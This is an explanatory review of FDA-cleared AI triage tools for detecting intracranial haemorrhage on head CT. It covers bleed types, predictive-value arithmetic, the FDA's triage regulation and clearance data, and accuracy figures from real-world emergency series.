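# FDA-cleared AI triage tools for intracranial haemorrhage on head CT: accuracy and workflow effects in real use

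## Brain bleeds, head CT and the reading queue

An intracranial haemorrhage (ICH) is bleeding anywhere inside the skull, whether in the brain tissue, in the brain's fluid spaces or between its coverings. It can be caused by a blow to the head, long-standing high blood pressure, a burst aneurysm (a weak bulge in an artery) or a clotting disorder. Doctors who suspect a bleed usually begin with a non-contrast head CT, a CT scan without injected dye, because most emergency hospitals have a scanner and the scan is quick. A radiologist, the doctor who interprets the images, then has to read the scan, which may be behind many others in the queue on a busy night.

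Triage tools for intracranial haemorrhage (ICH) analyse each head CT soon after it is taken and flag scans that may show a bleed, so that a radiologist reads those earlier. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls such tools computer-aided triage and notification (CADt) and has cleared several. A tool helps patients only if its flags are right often enough to deserve attention, radiologists open the flagged scans earlier than they otherwise would, and the earlier report brings treatment forward.

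### The five types of bleed

Radiologists classify a bleed by where the blood collects. *Nontraumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage* (2020), a radiology textbook chapter, lists five locations. An intraparenchymal haemorrhage is in the brain tissue and appears on an early scan as an evenly bright patch. An intraventricular haemorrhage is in the ventricles, the fluid-filled chambers deep in the brain, and makes the normally dark fluid look brighter on CT.

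The remaining types occur among the membranes that cover the brain. The outermost membrane, the dura mater, lines the skull, the thin arachnoid lies beneath it, and the pia mater clings to the surface of the brain. An epidural haematoma is a collection of blood between the skull and the dura. *Neuroimaging of Traumatic Brain Injury* (Douglas, Ro and colleagues, 2018) describes it as typically lens-shaped and often the result of a skull fracture and a torn artery. A subdural haematoma lies between the dura and the arachnoid, commonly after the veins that bridge this gap have torn. It tends to spread in a crescent over the brain, and it can also run along the falx and the tentorium, two folds of dura that partition the inside of the skull. In a subarachnoid haemorrhage, the blood is under the arachnoid, where cerebrospinal fluid circulates, and it appears on CT as bright lines in the grooves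 of the brain's surface or bright pools at its base.

Many patients have several types of brain bleed at once. *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* (Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,153 emergency head CTs collected over three months at Geneva University Hospitals, of which 331 showed a bleed. Of these, 130 showed more than one type, 70 only a subarachnoid bleed, 65 only a subdural, 58 only an intraparenchymal and 8 only an epidural.

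### Why some bleeds are hard to see

Radiologists can usually see acute blood easily if there is enough of it and the scan is done early, according to the online reference work Radiopaedia. CT measures how strongly each point in the head absorbs X-rays, using Hounsfield units (HU), with water at zero. A new clot measures 40–80 HU and rises to 80–100 HU as it contracts and loses fluid, which makes it brighter than the brain around it. It then fades by roughly 0.7–1.5 HU a day, according to one textbook chapter. After 8 to 14 days it typically matches the brain, and some weeks later it is darker. Even a large old subdural haematoma can therefore blend into the tissue beside it. *Tranexamic acid in traumatic brain injury* notes that blood may also not show on scans done soon after an injury, before it has clotted.

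Subarachnoid blood fades faster on CT because the surrounding fluid dilutes it. *Diagnosis of a subarachnoid hemorrhage with only mild symptoms using computed tomography* reports that CT detects close to 100% of these bleeds within 12 hours, 93% within a day and under 60% within a week. A small amount of blood mixed with fluid can look the same grey as brain on the scan.

A bleed's position can also make it hard to see. A convexity bleed lies over the outer curve of the brain, where a film of bright blood a few millimetres thick sits against the bright bone of the skull vault. Thin subdurals along the falx and tentorium are hard to see for a similar reason, because those folds can also look bright. In Geneva, residents (doctors training as radiologists) missed 12 bleeds; 7 were small patches of subarachnoid blood on the brain's surface and 3 were subdurals 2–5 mm thick. Kundisch, Hönning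 and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies*, examined 4,946 scans from a Berlin trauma centre and 17 hospitals linked to it. They found 29 bleeds that the first report had missed and a triage tool had flagged. Twenty were smaller than 5 mm; 9 lay beside the falx and 7 under the skull vault. The count excludes bleeds that both the radiologist and the software missed, so the real number of misses is probably higher.

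CT itself can also miss bleeding. *Comparative Study of Antemortem Computed Tomography (CT) Findings With Autopsy Findings* covers 34 fatal head injuries. Pathologists found subarachnoid blood in 29 cases, and CT had shown it in 16. They found subdural blood in 31, and CT had shown it in 25. Some of the bleeding found only at autopsy may have started after the scan, and people who die of head injuries are not typical emergency patients. But studies of triage tools usually use experts' reading of the CT as the reference standard, so they count a bleed that CT cannot show as no bleed.

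### Why time matters

A bleed can keep growing after the patient reaches hospital. Up to 30% of haematomas in the brain tissue enlarge within 24 hours, especially in the first three hours after the patient arrives, according to *Nontraumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage*. The skull cannot expand to make room. Douglas and colleagues explain that some blood and cerebrospinal fluid leave it at first, which keeps the pressure normal. Once this can no longer compensate, even a little more bleeding raises the pressure steeply and cuts the brain's blood supply. Treatment aims to prevent this. Radiopaedia's *haemorrhagic stroke* lists lowering systolic blood pressure to about 140 mmHg, reversing the effect of anticoagulants (blood-thinning drugs), draining fluid to relieve pressure and, case by case, surgery to remove the clot. An expanding epidural haematoma that threatens to displace the brain needs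 an emergency operation. Most bleeds do not lead to surgery. Of 171 patients with a confirmed bleed whose records Kundisch and colleagues could check, 31 had surgery and 97 went to intensive care for monitoring. Only studies of patients' outcomes can establish whether reading the scan some minutes sooner improves survival.

### From the scanner to the report

Suppose a woman has fallen at home and her head CT ends at 02:00. The scanner sends the images to the hospital's image archive, and her name appears on the worklist, the queue of scans waiting for a radiologist. *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023) describes a standard workflow without a triage tool, in which radiologists read scans in order of arrival, except for emergent cases, which a doctor asks them to look at immediately. Nobody rings the radiologist about this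 woman, who is awake and has only a headache. At 02:40 the radiologist opens her scan and sees a thin subdural haematoma. The radiologist files a preliminary report at 02:53, and the emergency doctors act on it. At 08:30 a senior radiologist checks the images and signs the final report.

Her waiting time, from the end of the scan until a radiologist opened it, was 40 minutes. The reading time, which the radiologist spent interpreting the scan, was 13 minutes. Turnaround time, from the end of the scan to the report, is roughly the sum of the two, here 53 minutes.

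Turnaround times need careful comparison because studies start and stop the clock at different points. Measured to the final report, the patient's turnaround was six and a half hours, although her doctors knew about the bleed before three in the morning. Some studies start the clock when the doctor orders the scan. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which the time from order to final report in emergency departments averaged 5.9 hours, with a median of 4.2. It also cites reading times of about 8 minutes for a normal head CT and 13–14 minutes for one with a bleed. If those figures are roughly typical, reading takes up a small part of a long turnaround, and the rest is spent waiting for the scanner, in the queue or for a senior colleague's signature.

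When a worried doctor telephones, the patient's scan goes to the front of the queue without any flag, which limits what software can add. Thompson and colleagues, who work at the FDA, therefore assume that the tool analyses only non-emergent scans, and they measure its accuracy on those alone. The patients who could benefit are those like the woman with the headache, whose bleed nobody strongly suspected.

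### Who reads at night

A hospital may have a specialist in brain imaging during the day and a trainee at night. In Geneva, a resident is on site around the clock and writes the preliminary report, which an attending (a fully qualified radiologist) later validates. *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* (Dean, Qadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system in Nottingham, where residents write provisional reports on overnight CT and MRI scans and consultants, the British counterpart of attendings, review the scans the next morning.

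At other hospitals, the radiologist reading the scan is in another building or city. *The Accuracy of On-Call CT Reporting in Teleradiology Networks* describes German radiologists who write preliminary reports at night for their own hospital and eight smaller ones. Many American hospitals buy this service from teleradiology companies, whose radiologists read scans remotely. *University-Based Teleradiology in the United States* distinguishes companies' final reports from preliminary ones that a radiologist at the hospital completes later. In Britain, *National audit of seven-day working care in radiology* found that 94% of hospitals relied on some combination of on-site and off-site consultants, trainees and teleradiologists to discuss and review acute cases.

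Evidence on night readers' errors comes from Geneva, Nottingham and Berlin. Geneva's residents caught 96.4% of the bleeds. In Nottingham, consultants disagreed with 59 of 506 overnight neuroradiology reports (11.7%), and 23 of the disagreements (4.5% of the reports) could have altered treatment. Those counts include every kind of finding, not only bleeds, and when Dean and colleagues followed up the discrepant cases after two years, they found no documented harm. In Berlin, 25 of the 29 missed bleeds dated from evenings, nights and weekends, but those hours make up 73% of the week, and an error rate can't be calculated without the number of scans from each period.

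A bleed missed at night can go unnoticed for a long time, though. *Clinical impact of diagnostic imaging discrepancy by radiology trainees* gives the example of a patient with a headache who goes home after a normal preliminary reading, and whose bleed is found at the final reading up to 36 hours later.

### How to measure a tool's accuracy

Researchers test a triage tool by comparing its flags with a reference standard, which is their method of deciding whether a scan shows a bleed. In Geneva, this was the attending's final report. Sensitivity is the share of scans with a bleed that the tool flags, and specificity is the share of scans without a bleed that it does not flag.

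To judge how far to trust a particular flag, a radiologist needs a different number, the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of flagged scans that show a bleed. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unflagged scans that show none. PPV and NPV both depend on prevalence, the share of all scans in the group that show a bleed.

Researchers might test a tool with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity on a set of scans in which half show a bleed. A hospital might then run it on 2,000 emergency scans, of which 5% show a bleed.

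| | Test set | Emergency scans |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 200 | 2,000 |
| Scans with a bleed | 100 | 100 |
| True flags | 90 | 90 |
| Missed bleeds | 10 | 10 |
| False flags | 5 | 95 |
| Scans rightly left unflagged | 95 | 1,805 |
| PPV | 95% | 49% |
| NPV | 90% | 99% |

The software has not become any worse. It flags the same 90 bleeds in both columns, but in the hospital it has 1,900 scans without a bleed on which to go wrong instead of 100, and 5% of 1,900 is 95. Writing Se for sensitivity, Sp for specificity and π for prevalence,

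$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{Se} \times \pi}{\text{Se} \times \pi + (1 - \text{Sp}) \times (1 - \pi)}$$

The denominator is the share of all scans that the tool flags, here 9.25%, or 185 of the 2,000. It shows how many scans the flags add to the front of the queue.

The high NPV in the second column is only limited evidence of accuracy, because bleeds are so rare there that a program that never flagged anything would have an NPV of 95%.

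Prevalence in real hospitals can be close to the example's 5% or several times higher, though still far below the test set's 50%. In Geneva, where 15.4% of scans showed a bleed, Pedrini and colleagues ran a triage tool from the Israeli company Aidoc and measured a sensitivity of 84%, a specificity of 94.4% and a PPV of 73.2%. At the Berlin network's prevalence of about 5.4%, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 46%. Prevalence also varies within a hospital. In Geneva, it was 20.1% when doctors mainly suspected a bleed and 8.9% when they suspected a stroke from a blocked artery.

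A PPV near 50% may be tolerable in triage because the tool can only change the order of reading, and a radiologist still reads every scan, flagged or not. It would be far too low for a test that decided treatment. A false flag moves a scan ahead of others that arrived earlier, and a bleed without a flag keeps its place or falls behind the flagged scans. For the woman with the headache, a correct flag might have led the radiologist to open her scan at 02:10 instead of 02:40. The radiologist would still have had to spend 13 minutes reading it and decide whether she had a bleed.

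## How the software works and what FDA clearance tests

Triage tools for head CT work in much the same way. The software receives a copy of the images, selects a usable set, calculates a score for a suspected bleed and notifies someone if the score is above a threshold. Companies publish little about how their tools work, so most public information comes from the documents that the FDA releases when it authorizes a tool. Those documents also describe the test that each tool passed, which usually compared its results with experts' readings of a few hundred stored scans.

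### From scan to notification

The first tool the FDA authorised as triage software was ContaCT, from the American company Viz.ai. It searches CT angiograms, which use injected dye to show the blood vessels, for a blocked large artery rather than a bleed. But the FDA's decision summary describes, in unusual detail, steps that the bleed tools share. Innolitics' *ContaCT*, a page in the consultancy's database of FDA device records, reproduces the summary.

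When a scan ends, forwarding software on the hospital's network sends a copy of the image files from the scanner, the archive or a router to a server. It selects the files by details such as the type of scan, stored in each file's header in DICOM, the standard format for medical images. The originals stay in the archive, so a radiologist can read them whether or not the copy arrives.

The software next has to find the right series. One head CT usually produces several, because the scanner can reconstruct the same data in thick or thin slices, in different planes, or with settings that bring out bone. ContaCT needs thin horizontal slices. In its validation test, Viz.ai could exclude a series if its slices were thicker than 0.625 mm, missing, out of order or unevenly spaced, if it showed only part of the skull, or if metal such as an aneurysm clip had spoiled the image. Slices can end up out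 of order when a technician corrects something by hand. Each bleed-detection tool has its own limits, and some accept much thicker slices.

A scan that the software rejects gets no flag. Unless the display marks it as unprocessed, the radiologist cannot tell it from a scan that the software analysed and found clear. Accuracy figures may also leave out rejected scans. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), a study by FDA researchers, defines sensitivity over only the scans that a tool processes. If a tool rejects 5% of scans with a bleed and flags 90% of the rest, its sensitivity by this definition is 90%, but it flags 85.5% of all scans with a bleed.

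For each accepted series, ContaCT removes the skull from the image, aligns the brain to a standard position, traces the large arteries and measures how far the dye extends along them. It sends an alert if the dye-filled stretch is shorter than 60 mm.

Bleed tools generally use a neural network that produces an answer from the image without such a measurement. A neural network is a long series of calculations with many adjustable numbers. During training, developers run scans with known answers through it, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers to bring the output closer to those answers. CuraRad-ICH, a bleed tool from the Seattle company CuraCloud, uses a network that processes the whole stack of slices as one three-dimensional object. The result is a score with no physical meaning of its own.

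The software flags a scan when its score reaches the operating threshold. Suppose it scores the thin subdural haematoma of the woman who fell at home at 0.55, and another patient's scan, which shows only a harmless calcium deposit, at 0.60. It would flag both scans at a threshold of 0.5 and neither at 0.7. No threshold can flag the bleed without also flagging the harmless scan, because the harmless scan has the higher score. Lowering the threshold catches more bleeds but also produces more false flags, and only a better network can catch more bleeds with fewer false flags.

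Developers summarise this trade-off with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen scan with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen scan without it. ContaCT's AUC was 0.91. Viz.ai chose the threshold in the last phase of development and then fixed it, so hospitals could not raise it to reduce false alarms. Some newer tools have several threshold settings. AuntMinnie's *Harrison.ai wins U.S. FDA clearance for acute infarct triage* describes a tool for strokes from blocked arteries that exceeded 80% sensitivity and specificity at multiple thresholds.

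### What the user sees, and what companies disclose

The notification goes either to the radiologist's worklist or to a specialist's phone. CuraRad-ICH sends a yes or no to separate worklist software, which the hospital must already have, and offers no preview image. NeuroICH, from the Texas company NeurocareAI, alerts a brain or stroke specialist, who can scroll through a preview of the scan on a phone, zoom in and adjust the contrast. The preview is for information only, and the specialist must open the full images on a proper workstation before making any treatment decision.

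The software does not show the user where the suspected bleed is in either case. FDA rules forbid triage software from marking or highlighting a location in the original image. A radiologist who finds no bleed on a flagged scan must therefore search the whole brain again or conclude that the flag was false, without knowing what triggered it.

Companies disclose even less about training. In its public summary, CuraCloud states only that it trained the algorithm on non-contrast head CTs labelled by experienced radiologists, without giving the number of scans, hospitals or scanner models. For NeuroICH, Innolitics found neither the size of the training set nor the method of labelling it. Viz.ai stated that its training scans came from multiple facilities, and the FDA blacked out part of what followed. A hospital with an unusual scanner, or with many patients recovering from brain surgery, cannot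 find out from these documents whether the developers trained the software on similar scans.

### The FDA's triage category

US law sorts medical devices into three classes. Class I devices need only general controls, class II devices must also meet "special controls" written for their type, and class III devices need premarket approval, the most demanding route. A new kind of device starts in class III, however low its risk, but its maker can ask for a lower class through De Novo classification. Viz.ai did this for ContaCT in September 2017, and the FDA granted the request on 13 February 2018. *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) added the new class II category to federal regulations.

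That decision made it much easier for later tools to reach the market. When the FDA announced the authorisation, it said makers of similar triage software could now use the 510(k) process, which requires a company to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. CuraCloud compared CuraRad-ICH with Accipiolx, a bleed tool from MaxQ AI, and NeurocareAI compared NeuroICH with Viz ICH, a bleed tool from the makers of ContaCT. By late 2025 the FDA had cleared more than 87 triage devices for all conditions, according to Mastrianni and colleagues, who found 12 for intracranial haemorrhage.

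The regulation's definition of triage software bars it from marking the images or removing any scan from the reading queue. The software must run alongside the standard of care, which remains the default for every patient. These limits separate it from software that points out abnormalities or helps diagnose them, which the FDA puts in other categories.

Under the special controls, the company must describe its algorithm to the FDA and test it on scans that represent the intended patients and equipment. The test set must include enough cases from important subgroups, such as stages of disease and types of scanner, to estimate accuracy in each. The company must also show that the device provides "effective triage", such as by improving time to review. The label must report the results, describe the test data and warn of situations in which the software may fail. The regulation does not require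 the label to describe the training data.

The regulation sets no minimum accuracy, but the usual goal is for the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval to exceed 80% for both sensitivity and specificity. Innolitics lists this goal for sensitivity in its analysis of the NeuroICH submission, and infers the same goal for specificity from the comparison with the predicate device. The FDA redacted the goals for ContaCT, but the results are consistent with the same threshold. Sensitivity was 87.8% (lower bound 81.2%) and specificity was 89.6% (lower bound 83.7%).

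The goal applies to the lower bound, so the measured figure has to exceed the goal by a margin that depends on the size of the test. A tool tested on 213 bleeds would need to flag about 86% of them. With 2,000 bleeds, about 82% would be enough because the interval would be much narrower.

### One clearance in full: CuraRad-ICH

The FDA cleared CuraRad-ICH in April 2020 under the number K192167. Innolitics' *CuraRad-ICH* reproduces the test summary from the software's developer, CuraCloud. The company collected 388 stored head CTs from 296 imaging facilities in 48 US states; 213 showed a bleed and 175 did not. In a blinded study, it ran the software on all the scans and compared the output with the known answers.

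The software flagged 193 of the 213 scans with a bleed, for a sensitivity of 90.6% (95% confidence interval 85.9–94.2%). It wrongly flagged 12 of the 175 scans without a bleed, for a specificity of 93.1% (88.3–96.4%). Both lower confidence bounds are well above 80%. CuraCloud reported that the results met the criteria it had set beforehand, but did not publish those criteria as numbers.

Because more than half of the test scans showed a bleed, CuraCloud recalculated the predictive values for a prevalence of 1% and of 15%.

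| Prevalence | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11.8% | 99.9% |
| 15% | 70% | 98.3% |
| 54.9% (the test set) | 94.1% | 89.1% |

The last row corrects the summary's figures for the test set, a PPV of 89.1% and an NPV of 91.8%, which do not match its own results. Of 205 flagged scans, 193 had a bleed, so the PPV is 94.1%. Of 183 unflagged scans, 163 had no bleed, so the NPV is 89.1%. The printed 91.8% is the share of all 388 scans that the software classified correctly. The error is unimportant because no emergency department has a prevalence near the test set's 55%. The first row matters more because it shows that in a hospital that scans many low-risk patients, only about one flag in eight would be right.

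CuraCloud also found no statistically significant differences by slice thickness, number of detector rows or scanner manufacturer. Sensitivity was 92.2% on slices up to 4 mm thick and 89.1% on thicker ones, and it ranged from 88.4% to 92.9% across scanners with different numbers of detector rows. The lack of significant differences is weak evidence that none exist, because if the 213 bleeds were split evenly between thin and thick slices, the sensitivity in each group would be uncertain by about six percentage points either way.

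The summary's specificities of 98.7% for thin slices and 93% for thick ones are also doubtful. A specificity of 98.7% requires a group of at least 75 scans, which would make the overall specificity about 95%, not the reported 93.1%. At least one of the three numbers is probably a misprint.

Processing took a mean of 43 seconds and a median of 33, with a range from 16 seconds to just over five minutes. Even the longest processing time was far shorter than the 40 minutes the woman's scan spent in the queue before the radiologist opened it. The test did not measure how long radiologists take to respond to a flag.

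### Label figures for other tools

NeurocareAI tested NeuroICH, which the FDA cleared in November 2024, on 376 stored scans, of which 135 showed a bleed. Three neurologists provided the reference standard. Sensitivity was 94.8% (89.7–97.4%) and specificity was 92.5% (88.5–95.2%). The average time to notification was 22 seconds, compared with 29 seconds for its predicate, Viz ICH. The summary describes the scans without a bleed as "normal studies". If they showed no abnormality at all, the test was easier than emergency work, where tumours, calcium deposits and changes from earlier surgery can all resemble blood.

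NeurocareAI also reported an AUC of 0.937, which is exactly the average of the sensitivity and the specificity. An AUC equals that average when it is calculated from yes-or-no outputs instead of scores, so this figure adds nothing to the other two and does not show how the tool would perform at a different threshold.

CINA Head, from the French company Avicenna.AI, has a labelled sensitivity of 91.4% and specificity of 97.5%. Mastrianni and colleagues collected the figures from the 510(k) summaries of all 12 bleed tools and found an average sensitivity of 93.6% and an average specificity of 93.4%. The table also shows the PPV each pair of figures would give at two prevalences, calculated with the formula from the previous section.

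| Tool | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV at 5% prevalence | PPV at 15% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CuraRad-ICH | 90.6% | 93.1% | 41% | 70% |
| NeuroICH | 94.8% | 92.5% | 40% | 69% |
| CINA Head | 91.4% | 97.5% | 66% | 87% |
| Average of 12 bleed tools | 93.6% | 93.4% | 43% | 72% |

Small differences in specificity have a large effect on the share of flags that are correct. CINA Head wrongly flags 2.5% of scans without a haemorrhage, about a third of NeuroICH's rate. At 5% prevalence, two-thirds of CINA Head's flags would be correct, compared with two-fifths of NeuroICH's. NeuroICH is more sensitive and would catch three or four more bleeds in every hundred.

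The table cannot show which tool is best, however, because each company tested its software on its own scans. The same software will have a higher sensitivity on a set with many large, fresh haemorrhages than on a set with many thin subdurals. Mastrianni and colleagues found that the summaries give no accuracy figures for individual types of bleed, so a buyer cannot use them to adjust for this difference. They therefore give no figure for small subarachnoid bleeds, the type that residents in Geneva missed most often.

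### What the test leaves unmeasured

In an emergency department, the software receives every head CT, including scans of patients who moved, have metal in their heads or have already been scanned twice that week. A clearance test uses stored scans selected by the company, and the selection can raise the results even if the company doesn't intend to mislead. For example, if it finds bleeds by searching old radiology reports, the set will contain none that the original radiologist missed, and those are the bleeds for which a second check would be most useful. Using consecutive patients avoids this problem, but at 5% prevalence a company would need more than 4,000 scans to obtain the 213 bleeds that CuraCloud tested.

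Recalculating the PPV for a lower prevalence, as CuraCloud did, adjusts for prevalence but assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in the hospital as in the test set. They may differ, because a hospital with fewer bleeds often also has a different mix of bleeds and other abnormalities. In Geneva, Pedrini and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 84% for one triage tool, almost ten percentage points below the average on the labels.

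The tests do not measure how radiologists perform with the software. A reader study, in which radiologists interpret the same scans with and without the software, could show whether flags make them more accurate or whether they read unflagged scans less carefully. Viz.ai did not conduct one, saying that its tool gives no diagnostic output beyond the notification. NeurocareAI did not mention one in its submission.

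Most of the tests also don't show how many minutes a tool saves. ContaCT's submission came closest. Viz.ai searched the radiology reports for when the radiologist told a specialist about a blocked artery. It found 44 patients with a recorded time whose blockage the software had also detected. On average, the radiologists notified a specialist 58.7 minutes after the scan, and the software did so after 7.3 minutes. The software was faster in 42 of the 44 cases.

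The two times behind the 51-minute difference mark different events. The radiologist had read the scan and found a blockage, whereas the software had produced an alert that someone still had to check. Viz.ai also obtained the software's times by running stored scans through it. No specialist received the alerts, so it is unknown how quickly one would have responded. The FDA acknowledged that the 44 cases might be a biased sample but judged the difference too large for bias to explain. The summaries for CuraRad-ICH and NeuroICH report only the software's speed. Five years after the ContaCT decision, Thompson and colleagues at the FDA wrote that the time saved in clinical practice remained unclear because most analyses of triage tools had concentrated on accuracy.

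### Why the FDA accepts it

The FDA's reasoning depends on a radiologist reading every scan regardless of what the software finds. In its decision on ContaCT, the FDA argued that a correct alert brings in the specialist sooner and a false alert takes a few minutes of the specialist's time. If the software misses a blockage, it sends no alert and the patient receives the usual care, so the FDA concluded that a miss adds no risk compared with that care.

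This argument is strong for a tool like ContaCT, which alerts a specialist by phone and does not change the radiologist's queue. It is weaker for software that reorders the queue, because a patient whose bleed it misses may wait longer than without the software. The FDA's 2020 classification lists delay to other patients among five risks of triage software, along with missed findings, use on unsuitable patients or images, device failure, and doctors treating the flag as a diagnosis. The FDA relies on testing before sale and information on the label to address all five. How long unflagged patients wait depends on how busy the hospital is, so a test on stored scans cannot measure that delay.

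### The attempt to end premarket review

In October 2025 the Australian radiology software company Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to exempt many such tools from the 510(k) requirement. The notice that the FDA (2025) published in December covers triage software and three categories of software that detect or diagnose disease. Under the proposal, a company with clearance for one triage tool could have sold others without a new submission, provided it monitored its products after sale, trained users and published information about the software. The special controls would have remained in force, but the FDA would no longer have checked the test results before these tools went on sale.

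Harrison.ai argued that regulation was keeping useful software out of American hospitals. In *Closing the AI innovation gap*, the company cites a projected shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033 and estimates that AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States. The Radiological Society of North America opposed the petition, objecting that the exemption would cover new products as well as small changes to existing ones, and that developers had trained most imaging models on retrospective data alone.

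The FDA had to decide whether premarket review was still necessary to assure safety and effectiveness. One factor it considers is whether users would readily notice a harmful change in a device before it hurt anyone. By law, the petition would have been granted automatically if the agency had not replied within 180 days. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* reported that the agency refused it on 1 April 2026, about 160 days after the submission. Most of the more than 45 public comments opposed the exemption.

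Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, gives the agency's reasons for rejecting the exemption. The FDA argued that a past clearance does not prove that a company will test its next product well. It had examined every submission over several years in one category of radiology software and had put each one on hold, partly because of deficiencies in the performance testing or its results. Many came from companies that already had a clearance for similar software. The agency also rejected the claim that radiologists would readily notice a decline in performance, because the true diagnosis is often unknown when they see the software's output.

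That last point is compatible with the reasoning behind the triage category, even though that reasoning depends on the radiologist to catch what the software misses. A radiologist can correct an error on one scan without knowing that the software now misses 15% of bleeds instead of 7%. To notice that, someone has to count the errors over hundreds of scans.

The 510(k) requirement therefore stayed in place for triage tools. The FDA pointed companies to an existing alternative, the predetermined change control plan, which lets a company change its software without a new submission if the agency has agreed to the changes in advance. Harrison.ai had continued to use the ordinary route. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database shows that the agency received a submission for the company's triage tool Annalise Enterprise on 28 November 2025, while the petition was pending, and cleared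 it 95 days later.

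## Accuracy in routine emergency use

Researchers usually test how a triage tool performs in practice by running it on consecutive scans, meaning every eligible head CT that a hospital took over some months, and comparing its flags with radiologists' findings. In nine series of cleared tools, from five countries, sensitivity ranged from 76% to 92%, below the 93.6% average on the labels. Specificity ranged from 74% to 98%, and PPV from 21% to 82%.

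### Earlier series, 2021 to 2024

The highest sensitivity comes from one of the oldest series. Voter, Meram and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy and Failure Mode Analysis of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, ran Aidoc's tool on 3,605 emergency scans of adults, taken at the University of Wisconsin–Madison in the second half of 2019. A neuroradiologist also read each scan. The series contained 349 bleeds (9.7% of scans). The software flagged 92.3% of them, with a specificity of 97.7% and a PPV of 81.3%. Voter and colleagues found this disappointing because earlier studies of the same product had reported a higher PPV.

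The researchers could only partly explain the software's errors. It did worse on patients who had had brain surgery, and its accuracy varied with the type and number of bleeds. Accuracy also varied with the patient's age, according to AuntMinnie's *How well can AI software spot intracranial bleeding on head CT?*. Numerical measures of brightness and texture did not differ significantly between the scans it got right and those it got wrong. Image quality made no difference either, according to Health Imaging's *Algorithm's 'unexpected' weakness raises larger concerns about AI's potential in broader populations*.

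Aidoc's tool did less well in two other emergency departments. *Utilization of Artificial Intelligence–based Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection on Emergent Noncontrast CT Images* (Seyam, Weikert and colleagues, 2022) covers the tool's first year at a Swiss university hospital. The study excluded no scans for poor image quality or earlier surgery, but the tool did not process the most severe trauma cases, for which a radiologist is already at the scanner. On 3,017 scans, the tool had a sensitivity of 87.2%, a specificity of 93.9% and a PPV of 70.5%.

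The other department is at an Australian trauma centre. *Retrospective analysis and prospective validation of an AI-based software for intracranial haemorrhage* covers 1,446 scans from the whole hospital. Overall sensitivity was 85.7%, but it was 90.1% for inpatients and 82.1% for the 884 emergency scans. Prevalence was 30.3% among inpatients and 6.3% in the emergency department. The paper reports an emergency PPV of 68.8%, but its counts of 46 true flags and 25 false ones give 64.8%. A whole-hospital figure can therefore overstate how accurate a tool will be in the emergency department.

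That caution applies to the two large American series from 2024. In *External Validation and Performance Analysis of a Deep Learning-Based Model*, Nada, Sayed and colleagues (2024) tested an FDA-cleared tool, which they do not name, on 5,600 scans from emergency, inpatient and outpatient units. Its sensitivity was 89%, its specificity 96% and its PPV 82%. A conference abstract of the same title by Nada, Khan and colleagues (2024) gives the counts, but with the labels for missed bleeds and false flags swapped. The published percentages fit only if the tool flagged 909 bleeds, missed 113, raised 196 false flags and correctly left 4,382 scans unflagged. The prevalence was therefore 18.2%, about three times that of the Australian emergency department, which helps to explain the high PPV. Accuracy varied with the patient's age, sex, history of trauma or surgery, blood pressure and smoking.

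*Sociodemographic biases in a commercial AI model for intracranial hemorrhage detection* (Trang, Putman and colleagues, University of Maryland, 2024) examined 9,736 consecutive scans taken over four months in one healthcare system. The tool, again Aidoc's, flagged 1,140 of 1,338 bleeds (85%) and wrongly flagged 478 scans, for a specificity of 94% and a PPV of 71%.

Trang and colleagues mainly examined whether the software performed worse for some groups of patients. PPV was 67.3% in women and 72.7% in men, and 66.7% in Black patients against 73.2% in everyone else. They call these differences biases, but PPV depends on prevalence as well as on the software. If sensitivity and specificity were the same for both sexes, a prevalence of about 12% in women and 15% in men would produce the whole gap between them, and those figures are consistent with the overall prevalence of 13.7%. The differences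 in sensitivity are harder to explain. Sensitivity fell to 78.8% among patients from neighbourhoods in the third quarter of a national deprivation index. Oddly, the drop appears in the third quarter and not the most deprived one, and with this many comparisons one or two will look significant by chance. *Real-World Performance Evaluation of a Commercial Deep Learning Model for Intracranial Hemorrhage* (Chavoshi, Mansuri and colleagues, 2025) has since examined performance across patient groups at Emory University.

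*Revolutionizing Intracranial Hemorrhage Diagnosis* gives Viz ICH a sensitivity of 85.3%, a specificity of 98.3% and a PPV of 81.3% on 4,203 scans. Radiologists reported a bleed on 9.2% of the scans.

### The US veterans' teleradiology service

The largest series, which also reported the lowest sensitivity, comes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, whose radiologists read urgent scans remotely for veterans' hospitals across the country. *Deep Learning to Detect Intracranial Hemorrhage in a National Teleradiology Program* (Del Gaizo, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) evaluated version 1.0 of Avicenna.AI's CINA on 61,704 consecutive head CTs from January 2023 to February 2024. According to *VA National Teleradiology Program Noncontrast Head CT for AI ICH Evaluation (2021–2024)*, a published description of the data, the tool returned an error on 3,383 of the scans (5.5%). The accuracy figures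 exclude those scans.

Of the remaining 58,321 scans, 1,576 (2.7%) showed a bleed according to the radiologist's report. CINA flagged 1,192 of those and missed 384, for a sensitivity of 75.6%. It also flagged 4,464 scans without a reported bleed, for a specificity of 92.1%. About one flag in five was correct (PPV 21.1%). If bleeds were equally common in the scans that caused errors, CINA flagged about 71% of all the bleeds that passed through the service.

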